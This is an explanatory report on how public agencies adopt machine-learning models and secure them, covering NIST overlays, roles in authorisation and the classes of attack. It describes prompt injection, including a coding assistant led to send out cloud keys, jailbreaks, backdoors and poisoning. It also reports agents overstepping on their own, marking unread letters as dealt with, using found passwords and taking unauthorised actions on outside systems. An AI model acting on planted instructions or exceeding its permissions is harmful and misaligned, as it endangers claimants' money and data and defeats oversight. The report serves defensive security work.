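# Security Standards and Specialist Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models in Public Agencies

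## How public agencies come to use machine-learning models

Public agencies use machine-learning models to sort letters, summarise medical notes, match travellers' faces at airports, look for fraud and answer questions from the public. To build a model, developers collect examples rather than writing out every rule, and a procedure called training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Attackers can exploit models in ways that do not work on ordinary software, and agencies increasingly use them in systems that handle payments and private records. Governments have therefore begun to write security standards for models and to ask specialists to test them.

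The United States publishes the fullest count of these uses. In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, released an inventory of 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence (AI) at 56 agencies. The year before, the total was 1,757, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Many of the entries are still plans. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of those. Some 102 uses ran on a version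 of Microsoft's Copilot, so a weakness in that product could appear in many offices at once.

### Models, systems and agents

Predictive models take in a case and return a score or a category, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent or the label "change of address". Language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text, generate text such as answers, summaries and draft letters. Training either kind of model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has that file can run, study and alter the model, though even an expert cannot read the model's rules from the weights as a programmer reads code.

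An AI system is the model together with the software, data, permissions and people around it. Most of the security questions concern the system, because the same model can be nearly harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, a model that drafts a paragraph for a clerk to read can embarrass the agency, but the same model can lose the agency money if it is connected to the payments database.

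An agent is an AI system that can take actions through other software as well as produce text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes agents as systems that can automate complex tasks on a user's behalf. Agencies can drift into using them by adding one function at a time. America.gov, a federal portal that President Trump launched in September 2026, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer plain-language questions about government services. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* mentions plans to add passport renewal and Medicare enrolment later in the year. A chatbot can explain how to renew a passport, but the portal would need an agent to carry out the renewal.

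The vocabulary in American documents changed in the same month. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal bodies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The legal definition stayed as it was, and agencies did not have to alter older documents, as the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* makes clear. Three names that matter for model security changed as a result:

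- NIST's centre for evaluating AI, CAISI, became CAISSI, which stands for the title of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its earlier assessments still carry the name CAISI, which is the one readers will mostly meet.
- The AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which works on protecting military and intelligence systems and defence contractors, is now NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*.
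- COSAiS, a NIST project that adapts standard security safeguards to AI, became COSIS on 20 October, under the title NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

Federal agencies have not settled on one term. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that several departments' websites used both terms in early December.

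### Build, buy or download

An agency can build a model, pay to use one as a service, or download one that its developer has published. The choice determines how much of the model the agency can later examine and change, and therefore how much anyone checking its security can examine.

An agency that builds its own model can see and change the training data, the weights and the code. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) built its own tool to scan the messages benefit claimants post in their online accounts and flag those that suggest a risk of harm. *Urgent Journal Messages*, DWP's public entry for the tool, lists no external supplier. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that the department can put in new weights and search terms when it retrains the model, and that a flag can mark material for retraining. Claimants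 post about two million messages a month. Before DWP had the tool, case managers flagged messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

Few agencies have the staff to build machine-learning models themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at five agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials at all five called the shortage of data scientists and software engineers an obstacle. Agencies therefore often pay a company to build a model to order. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, hired a single vendor to develop a tool that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. The contract then determines what the agency can see of the model and do with it. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that they could not share their damage-assessment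 model's outputs with state partners because they had not obtained the necessary data rights when they awarded the contract.

When an agency buys a model as a service, the model normally stays on computers that the supplier runs or rents. The agency sees the text it sends, the text it gets back, and whatever documentation the supplier has agreed to provide, but usually not the weights or the training data. It still controls the standing instructions that go with each request, the files the model can search, the databases the model can write to, and the points at which a person has to approve. The supplier can replace the model itself. Commercial developers update their models continually, as GAO notes, so a model that an agency tested in March may not be the one it is running in June.

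GAO examined 13 acquisitions, covering 44 contracts and agreements, and most of the contracts were for services. The auditors picked the cases for variety, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common any one problem is, but it does show how an agency ends up with less control than it would like. This usually happens because the agency wants to buy quickly. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said that awarding a new contract under the ordinary procurement rules can take two years. Ordering from an existing contract is much faster, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, announced government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. But the terms of an existing contract are already set. FEMA used one to meet its deadlines for a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, and its officials then found that they could not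 require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the award.

Agencies sometimes acquire a model without deciding to. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. An agency in that position has written no security or other requirements for the model because it did not know it was buying one.

Agencies can also lose access to a model they use. Government Executive reported in April 2026 that agencies had named Anthropic's Claude in 25 inventory entries when the administration ordered them to drop the company's software. The order came after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use the software for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

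The remaining route is to download open weights, which a developer has published for others to run. The agency can then keep the model on machines it controls, hold on to one version for as long as it likes, train it further on its own examples (fine-tuning) and cut it off from the internet. Although the agency can inspect every number in the file, it often cannot inspect how the developer produced those numbers. If someone tampered with the training data, the downloaded model will contain the effects.

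DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two tools that process about 25,000 scanned letters a day. One picks out people who may need urgent help, and the other sorts the remaining letters into nine themes. Both use BART, a model with about 406 million weights published by Facebook's AI laboratory. DWP chose a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To sort letters, the software turns each label into a sentence, something like "this letter is about a change of bank details", and the model estimates how strongly the letter supports it. DWP can add a label by writing a new sentence, without retraining the model.

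DWP strips personal details from each letter before its text reaches the model. The system has no internet connection, but it runs on Amazon's cloud, and most of its developers came from the consultancy Accenture. In practice, agencies combine these routes, and one that holds the model's weights itself may still rely on two or three outside companies.

### Who answers for the system

NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) lists nearly twenty federal security roles inside an agency, but for most purposes readers need to know only three of them and two outsiders. The **system owner** is the manager who is responsible for the system and gathers the evidence that it is safe to run. The **supplier** provides the model or the software around it. The **assessor** checks whether the safeguards are in place and working. The **authorising official** is the senior person who decides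 whether the system may run. The **auditor**, usually from another body, later examines whether the agency followed the rules.

Most of these people appear in DWP's account of its letter-sorting tools. The owner is the department's Head of Digital Channels and the supplier is Accenture. DWP's digital security team reviewed the system and found no vulnerabilities, and DWP also lists the Government Internal Audit Agency among those that assessed it. DWP deserves credit for publishing this much, but the security reviewers worked for the department that wanted the tool, and DWP does not describe what they tried.

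These people work from laws, standards and guidelines, which differ greatly in how far they bind an agency. A law is a rule that a legislature has passed and courts can enforce. A standard is a published specification precise enough to check a system against, and it binds an agency only where a law, an order or a contract requires the agency to follow it. A guideline is advice that an agency may depart from. A security control is a single safeguard that a standard lists and an assessor can check, such as allowing only named staff to change a claimant's bank details.

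In the United States, this process leads to one decision, the authorisation to operate. NIST's *authorization to operate* defines it as a senior official's decision to let a system run and to explicitly accept the risk it poses to the agency, individuals and the country, based on an agreed set of controls. OMB's purchasing guidance tells agencies to obtain this decision before they deploy an AI system. For a bought service, an official can issue an authorisation to use, which relies on evidence that another organisation has already assembled (NIST's *authorization to use*). This saves work, but the official then depends on another organisation's tests of a supplier's model.

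The official accepts the residual risk, which NIST's *residual risk* defines as the portion left once security measures are in place. NIST's main manual on the subject, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, states that some residual risk remains whatever the response, that only the authorising official can accept it, and that the official cannot delegate the acceptance. Where an outside provider runs the safeguards, the agency has to make sure that the provider supplies the information the official needs. This may be the hardest part when a model is bought as a service, since much of what an official would want to know is the supplier's trade secret.

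### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives several thousand letters a day and buys an assistant to help with them. A scanner turns each letter into text. A language model, which the office rents as a service, reads the text, finds the claimant's file, summarises the request and drafts a reply for a caseworker to check and send. To save more time, the office also lets the assistant update case records with new addresses, phone numbers and bank details, and note when a medical certificate has arrived. Being able to update records makes the assistant an agent. DWP's real tools do much less. They attach labels and produce a daily list, and staff decide what to do. The department says that the output plays no part in decisions about entitlement.

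The most obvious thing an attacker could want from the office's assistant is money. DWP labels some of its incoming post "Change of Bank", so these requests are routine, and an assistant that acts on a fraudulent one sends somebody's rent money to a stranger. Information may be just as useful to an attacker. DWP's scanner looks for letters about suicide, domestic violence and drug misuse, which suggests what such files hold, and a violent former partner may want only a current address. A claimant might want the file to record evidence that never arrived. Someone with a grudge might want urgent letters misfiled so that no one opens them for a week.

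The NSA describes AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The diverted payment is an example of doing the wrong thing, and the leaked address is an example of revealing it. A model could also learn the wrong thing if the office or its supplier later trains it on past letters, because some of those letters may come from people who want to shape what it learns.

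The assistant processes whatever the public sends in, so anyone who can mail a letter can give the model text that poses as instructions, without breaking into the office's network. The caseworker who checks each draft reply may notice a strange one, but in the arrangement described here nobody checks the record updates. The office cannot repair the model because it belongs to the supplier. The office can remove the assistant's permission to change bank details, but caseworkers would then have to enter those changes themselves, which is part of the work the office bought the assistant to avoid.

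## What model security covers and what it does not

Model security is how well a model and the system around it work as intended and protect confidential information when someone attacks them. Security specialists usually divide it into three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, integrity means that nobody can improperly change it or what it does, and availability means that it works when its users need it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks, used the same aims in an exercise on AI incidents. SecurityWeek reported that the exercise covered events that put one of the three at risk and disrupted the system enough that someone had to intervene.

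All three apply to the benefits office and its letter-reading assistant. An attack on confidentiality might extract a claimant's address from the files, or it might extract the model's training examples, its weights or the standing instructions the office has given it. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the result the attacker wants, such as a change of bank details. An attack on availability can work without crashing anything. Some inputs make a model do far more computation than usual, and an attacker can hide a line in a letter instructing a language model to carry out a long, pointless task before it answers.

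NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed catalogue of such attacks. It sorts them by the stage at which the attacker strikes, the attacker's aim, and what the attacker controls and knows. It keeps the three classic aims, though it calls confidentiality "privacy". For models that generate content, it adds a fourth aim, bypassing the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce. The catalogue is voluntary and has no legal force.

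In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, as is usually the case for an outsider attacking a rented model. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute that imitates the target, develop an attack on it, and then use that attack on the original. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories.

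### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a finished model misclassifies it. The attacker needs to control only that input. In the textbook version, the attacker starts from an input *x* and looks for the smallest change *δ* that makes the model give *x + δ* the label the attacker wants. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate whether to raise or lower the value of each pixel. Without the weights, the attacker can still search by trial and error, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods.

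State unemployment offices faced cruder attempts during the pandemic. Several used the company ID.me to check applicants' faces, and in the second half of 2020 ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the check. People wore masks, or showed the camera deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later wore various wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. These methods required no calculus, and a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages likewise found that real attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing the best change.

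Text is harder to alter unnoticed because the altered sentence must keep the meaning the sender needs. However, DWP publicly names the open model that sorts its letters, so anyone can download it and test different wordings on their own computer.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker has to control some of the training examples, their labels, the training code or the weights.

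In DWP's tool for spotting urgent messages, for example, claimants write the messages and staff decide which ones are urgent. An attacker writing as a claimant would control the examples but not the labels, which Vassilev and colleagues consider a realistic threat. They could send many messages that use the vocabulary of real distress but that staff rightly mark as routine. If the department retrained the model on these messages, the model might give those words less weight. Researchers have done the equivalent to a spam filter by filling spam with words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block ordinary mail.

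Damage on that scale usually shows up in a model's accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Researchers have planted backdoors in face recognition systems and triggered them with ordinary sunglasses or earrings. At an airport gate, a traveller wearing the right earrings could pass as someone else, even if the system had performed well in every test with ordinary photographs. The attacker would need to control the training data and, later, what the traveller wears at the gate.

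Vassilev and colleagues concede that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world. The cases they document include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016, and Google's spam filter, which attackers sent millions of emails. Both systems kept learning from whatever strangers sent them. An agency that retrains its model occasionally, on material its staff have reviewed, is probably much less exposed. But an agency that rents a language model depends on how carefully the supplier filtered text from the open web. An attacker may be able to buy an expired domain that a training set still links to.

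### Extracting data and weights

Models can give away what they learned from, and an attacker may need only to send queries and read the answers. Suppose a public hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease. Anyone who can confirm that a neighbour's record was in the training set has learned the diagnosis. The simplest test for this relies on the fact that training reduces a model's error, or loss, on the examples it sees. The attacker feeds in the neighbour's record and guesses that it was a training example if

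loss(record) < average loss on the training examples.

The attacker has to know most of the record already, and needs some way of estimating that average.

A related attack reconstructs entire records. The US Census Bureau studied how well an outsider could do this with census data, and the results led it to protect the 2020 release with differential privacy, which limits how much any output can reveal about one person.

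Language models sometimes memorise passages word for word. Researchers have recovered email addresses at rates above 8% from certain models, although the models may attach an address to the wrong person. Users can also extract a model's standing instructions. For some combinations of model and data, a few fixed requests extracted more than 60% of them. In a benefits office, those instructions might describe which letters the assistant passes to a human.

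Attackers can also use a model's answers to build a copy of it. The copy cannot be exact, but it may be good enough. With a copy of a tax office's fraud model, a fraudster could revise a false return until the copy passed it, then file it.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

These attacks work on models that follow written instructions, so fraud-scoring and face-matching models are not vulnerable in the same way. For prompt injection, the attacker must control something the model will read, such as a letter, a web page or a calendar entry, but needs no account on the system or knowledge of the weights. In the benefits office, a letter could contain a sentence telling the assistant to summarise the claim wrongly or to include another claimant's address in its reply.

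Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), an account of a report by the Center for Internet Security, describes how injected text can remain in an agent's database and affect later sessions. In one demonstration, a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions and sent code and cloud access keys to an outside address on the tool's default list of permitted destinations. State governments are widely exposed to this kind of attack. In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

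A jailbreak comes from the user, who needs no access beyond the ability to type to the model. For instance, a member of the public might get a city's chatbot to write threats it normally refuses to write by presenting the request as role-play or in a form that the developer's safety training did not cover. The victim is often a third party, whereas prompt injection often harms the user, who may never see the planted text. If the weights are public, a determined user can instead retrain the model until it stops refusing.

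### Supply-chain compromise

An attacker can also tamper with a model before the agency obtains it. This requires control over a supplier's training data, weights or software, or over the site from which the agency downloads them. An office that downloads a free model to sort its post might get a copy with a backdoor. Fine-tuning the model on the office's own letters may not remove the backdoor, since researchers have built some that survive both fine-tuning and further safety training. Agencies that run models on modest hardware often compress them by storing the weights at lower precision, and researchers have produced models that appear harmless at full precision but become harmful once compressed.

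Attackers also target the software around a model. In July 2025, an update to Amazon's coding assistant for a popular code editor contained a prompt for the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a fix two days later.

### Accuracy, fairness, safety and hacking skill

Models also fail without an attacker. If the assistant misreads a change of address as a change of bank because the handwriting is poor, the office has an accuracy problem. Vassilev and colleagues leave such faults out of their catalogue. Fairness concerns whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Safety is broader and concerns whether a system harms people for any reason, including attacks.

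Making a model more secure can make it less accurate or less fair. Developers can make a face matcher harder to fool by training it on doctored photographs, but it will usually become less accurate on ordinary ones, and its errors may fall less evenly across groups. An agency that chooses the more secure matcher may therefore wrongly turn away more travellers. Bias can also make a model easier to attack. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a scenario in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked video while officials are relying on it to judge a video of great diplomatic importance. Even if the bias is accidental, a forger who knew about it could make the kind of fake that the tool is more likely to miss.

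According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering guidance with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

A model's skill at attacking other systems is separate from its own resistance to attack. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a presentation for NIST, Nelson (2026) distinguishes incidents in which AI is the target from those in which attackers use it to deceive people, for example by making phishing messages more convincing.

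### Hard cases

Suppose an agency's chatbot writes a convincing fake letter from the tax office the first time a user asks for one. This is a failure of safety policy, because the developer or the agency should have forbidden it and did not. It is not a jailbreak, since the user had no restriction to get round. It would be a security problem if the agency had set a restriction and users could defeat it. The failure may also matter for security if the model reads outside material, because a model that refuses its user very little may also refuse very little when a stranger's letter contains instructions. Confirming this requires testing the model with planted instructions, not just counting how many harmful requests it refuses.

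Attacks on fraud models can be hard to distinguish from honest behaviour. Suppose a model treats round-number expenses as suspicious, and an advice charity that notices this tells claimants to give exact amounts and attach receipts. Honest claimants who follow the advice are not attacking the model. NIST's catalogue defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a model misperform, and here the model is correctly clearing honest people. But if a fraudster follows the same advice, it is evasion. The two claim forms could look identical, and the model has no way to check whether the expenses were real. The advice also makes the round-number signal less useful for all claims, and the agency would have to deal with that loss of accuracy even if no fraudster had seen the advice.

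A model may be excellent at finding flaws in software and still be easy to hijack. Federal benchmarks of cyber capability measure that skill, so a high score is not evidence that the model will resist a planted instruction. A capable agent can also do more damage than a clumsy one once someone hijacks it. An agency therefore has reason to ask about both skill and resistance to hijacking, and to be wary of a supplier that answers a question about resistance with a result about skill.

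The hardest case is an agent that oversteps when nobody is attacking it. An assistant told to clear a backlog might mark unread letters as dealt with, or use a password it found in a file. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI listed this as a security risk of agents, since even a model nobody has tampered with may threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA named such events "SI control incidents" and limited the term to significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary had instructed. Actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoor therefore fall outside it, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains.

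Strictly, model security requires an attacker, so it doesn't cover an agent that oversteps on its own. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga lists Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms among the outside systems affected by agents that took unauthorised actions during developers' training runs or tests. Those two bodies had to deal with an intrusion whether or not an attacker had caused it. In practice, the permissions that contain a hijacked agent also contain one that oversteps on its own, and an agency should plan for both.

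### The case for ordinary software security

One might reply that agencies need no separate discipline for any of this. NIST supplies most of the argument in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from its project to adapt standard controls to AI:

1. A model is software running on ordinary computers, so its security depends heavily on theirs.
2. Agencies already have a catalogue of controls for such systems, NIST's SP 800-53, and procedures for applying and assessing them.
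3. Those controls can manage risks to AI by methods similar to those for any other software, once someone has adapted them to the kind of system.
4. Agencies should therefore apply and adapt the controls they have, and need nothing else.

The first two premises are sound, and the third holds in many cases. Copying the weights from a badly protected server is ordinary theft. Strict control over who can edit the training data makes poisoning harder. If the benefits assistant has no permission to change bank details, no letter can make it do so. Amazon could fix its coding assistant in two days because the harmful text was in the software around the model.

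The third premise is doubtful when the fault is in what the model has learned. In an ordinary program, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, rewrite them and check that the fault has gone. A model has no such lines, so the developer can only retrain it, or put filters around it, and test again. Such repairs have often failed. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that designed attacks against 13 published defences against evasion and got past all of them. They also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger the behaviour. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore does not remove it. The result does not establish how hard that prompt is to find, and making it harder to find is still worthwhile. In January 2026 CAISI was still asking the public how patching an agent differs from patching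 other software.

Language models receive instructions and data in one stream of text, a problem that predictive models mostly avoid. Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into boxes meant for names, and programmers learned to pass the command and the name separately so that the database would never run a name as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between the office's instructions and a claimant's letter. Developers can train it to give the letter less authority, but they cannot guarantee that it will do so. Access controls limit what an assistant can do if it follows commands in a letter, but they do not stop it from following them.

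When developers update ordinary software, they can usually say which functions they changed, and an agency can concentrate its checks there, but retraining a model can change its responses to inputs that nobody had in mind. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and that the result may change with more training, greater capability or the discovery of a new attack. If an agency rents the model, the supplier may decide when to retrain it.

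So the fourth step does not follow, because an agency that applies every ordinary control well has limited the damage a misled model can cause but may still not know how easily someone can mislead the model. It may not find out afterwards either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 doubted that the usual monitoring of networks and logins would catch prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. They also pointed out that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. For example, an investigator at the benefits office might give the suspect letter to the assistant the next morning and get a good summary.

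## How technical security standards for machine learning are written

In 2025 NIST decided to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, to AI instead of writing a new catalogue. It is doing so through overlays, which are selections of controls adjusted for one kind of system. An overlay's writers can add controls to the usual set, remove some, reword them, or fill in values the catalogue leaves blank. Overlays already exist for industrial equipment, high-performance computers and national security systems, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), a set of slides from a January meeting.

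### From a workshop to an outline

The AI overlays grew out of a workshop in April 2025. NIST had proposed a high-level document on AI and cybersecurity, and both federal agencies and companies asked NIST to add practical instructions and not to duplicate existing work. In NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI*, Victoria Pillitteri, who leads the team that writes the government's risk management guidance, gave two reasons against a single overlay for all AI. Many controls work the same way for a model as for any other software, so repeating them would only make the document longer. Many organisations will also use AI without building it, so they don't need a developer's controls.

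NIST published a concept paper on 14 August 2025 with five proposed use cases, each of which would get its own controls:

- **Generative AI.** Staff use a language model for internal work such as summarising documents. The model may run on the organisation's computers or a supplier's, and may search internal files, the web or both.
- **Predictive AI.** A model classifies, recommends or scores, for example in judging credit applications.
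- **A single agent.** ExecutiveGov gives the example of an office assistant that creates calendar entries.
- **Several agents working together.**
- **AI developers.** These controls protect the things a developer makes, such as weights and training data.

A benefits office would use the predictive overlay for a fraud-scoring model and the single-agent overlay for its letter-reading assistant, because the assistant updates records. A chatbot that answers the public's questions does not clearly fit any overlay, since the generative use case, as NIST described it that September, covers only internal users.

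Along with the paper, NIST opened a group on the messaging service Slack, announced in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. Anyone may join, ask questions of the NIST staff in charge and comment on working drafts. Participants don't vote, and NIST staff read the comments and decide what goes into the drafts. This makes the process simple, but the result depends on how much time those staff have.

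Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, a presentation to prospective contributors, complained that existing guidelines are often very high-level. They wanted guidelines that people can "consistently" assess, so that two assessors would reach the same verdict on the same system. In their four-step method, the writers pick a use case, assess what could go wrong in it, choose and adapt controls for those risks, and compare the result with what an organisation already does. For model poisoning, they listed eleven controls that might help, all of them already in the SP 800-53 catalogue. These include restricting access, recording the approved configuration, checking files for unauthorised changes and vetting suppliers.

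NIST (2026) released the first actual text, an annotated outline of the predictive overlay, on 8 January 2026. The outline reduced four earlier scenarios to two. In one, a model uses sensor data to predict when machines will fail. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs, so outsiders supply its input. NIST assumes that the organisation has already put in place its "moderate" baseline, the standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. An agency that lacks these controls can't use the overlay as a substitute. NIST was unsure enough about this assumption to ask participants in the January workshop for alternatives.

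The outline discusses eleven controls and lists 48 more that NIST might include. Some of these are plainly relevant, such as penetration testing and checks on a component's origin, but the relevance of others, such as automatic voltage control, is harder to see. At the workshop, NIST asked whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which people would stop using the document.

NIST has missed its own dates. According to its FAQ, it first hoped to have a public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for both the introductory and predictive volumes to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June 2026. Drafts of the generative, developer and agent volumes would follow in that order, leaving agents until last even though they are the systems in which a successful attack can do the most direct damage. NIST would finish the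 series in 2027 if it had the resources. When NIST renamed the project and updated its page on 20 October 2026, the page still listed nothing later than the January outline.

### One control worked through

RA-5, the control on vulnerability scanning, illustrates what an overlay changes. In the catalogue, it requires an organisation to scan its systems and applications for weaknesses at a frequency the organisation chooses, and again whenever someone reports a new weakness that might affect them. The text leaves a blank for the frequency, which an agency might fill in with "monthly". The organisation must also analyse the results, fix genuine problems within a time it chooses, and share what it learns with named staff.

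NIST's outline fills in that blank for predictive models. The organisation should scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or to the pipeline of data and software that feeds it, and at intervals based on its own risk assessment. In an added paragraph of discussion, NIST asks organisations to consider how their scanning tools can cover the parts specific to these systems, such as machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and the model files.

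Suppose the benefits office retrains its fraud model on the first of every month. An assessor would follow SP 800-53A, the companion to the catalogue, which allows a control to be checked by examining documents, interviewing staff, or testing the process or tool. Without the overlay, the assessor asks for the scanning policy and monthly reports, talks to the people who run the scans, and perhaps watches one. With the overlay, the assessor also needs the retraining log to check whether a scan followed each change. This is an improvement because an office that scans its servers faithfully but has never considered that the model changes would now fail the check.

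The new wording also leaves a good deal open. If the office retrained on 1 March and scanned on 20 March, it did scan after the change, and the outline sets no time limit. The office could argue that routine retraining on similar data isn't a "significant" change. Assessors might disagree about whether to accept this, which is the inconsistency that Pillitteri and Vassilev wanted to remove. The final part of the wording still lets the organisation choose its regular interval.

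The larger difficulty is that a conventional scanner finds only known flaws, because it works by comparing installed software with lists of them. It would detect that the office is running an outdated library through which an intruder could reach the training data, but it would miss a backdoor in the weights, since no public list describes it. The outline nevertheless links RA-5 to two forms of poisoning in NIST's attack catalogue. That link is defensible if the scan is meant to close the route by which a poisoner gets in, but an assessor who marks RA-5 as met has learned very little about whether somebody has already poisoned the model.

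NIST adjusted the other ten controls even less. The outline does not change what any of the eleven controls requires, and it fills in a blank only in RA-5. Everything else it adds is discussion, which explains a control without adding obligations for the organisation. NIST offered the eleven as illustrations, so later drafts may go further.

Another example, on quality metrics, comes close to requiring a result. Under it, organisations should not deploy a model until it meets measures that may include resilience against known attacks, but they choose the measures and could choose easy ones. A further example, on unauthorised commands, calls for software that inspects incoming data for system commands. This is sensible for a model that receives sensor readings, but it won't carry over easily to the generative volume, because a planted instruction to a language model can be an ordinary English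 sentence.

### The profile and the questions about agents

The high-level document that NIST proposed at the April 2025 workshop became the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596). *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), the preliminary draft, came out that December. It explains what AI changes about each outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of what any organisation's security programme should achieve. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI. Only the first of these areas directly concerns model security.

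The profile and the overlays work at different levels. One outcome in the framework is that an organisation identifies, validates and records the vulnerabilities in its assets, and a chief information security officer can plan a budget around that. The control RA-5 specifies what the people running the systems should scan and when, which an assessor can check. Megas and colleagues describe the overlays as the "implementation-focused" counterpart to their own work.

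Far more people took part in the profile. More than 6,500 belonged to its community of interest, according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025), and the draft drew over 1,400 comments. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) sets out how NIST proposed to respond to the comments, and is an example of a standard becoming less specific as it develops.

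NIST's draft profile gave every outcome a priority from 1 to 3. Security chiefs had told NIST that they were busy with current operations and would benefit from knowing what to do first. Commenters found the levels unclear, and some wanted a fourth. By April 2026 NIST preferred to drop priorities altogether. It reasoned that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, and that an organisation might struggle to get money for something vital to it that was ranked low in the profile. NIST also worried that the rankings would become outdated, since today's priority may soon be normal practice.

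A second argument concerned the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft used wherever the writers had found no issues specific to AI. Encrypting a file of weights, for instance, is no different from encrypting any other file. Commenters objected that the phrase was vague and could hide real differences. One suggestion was to agree minimum standards for areas such as monitoring data, agents' privileges and failure-recovery tests. NIST considered reminding organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, and to the channels through which AI acts, so that people could verify the results. It preferred a shorter statement that it had identified no AI-specific considerations and that the existing security programme was sufficient. The new wording is clearer than the original phrase, but it gives assessors less guidance than the longer version would have.

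In its announcement of the profile, NIST said it planned to publish the next draft, the initial public draft, in 2026. In mid-November, the status on the project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, was still "Reviewing Comments".

CAISI published its request for information on agent security the same day the overlay outline came out. The request is at an earlier stage than the other two documents because it proposes no text. It asked about threats peculiar to agents, ways to make agents more secure, gaps in existing cybersecurity methods when applied to agents, ways to measure an agent's security, and ways to limit and monitor what a running agent can access. CAISI gave the public until 9 March 2026 to answer, and said the answers could inform future voluntary guidelines and its own research. They will presumably also inform the agent overlay, since NIST has committed to writing controls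 for agents while it is still asking how to measure their security.

### Britain's code and ETSI

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology began consulting on a draft Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in May 2024 and published the final version in January 2025. It based the code on guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre had issued with foreign partners in 2023. Civil servants wrote the code and ministers approved it without a vote. The code is voluntary and consists of 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions that assign duties to particular people, mainly model developers, system operators and data custodians.

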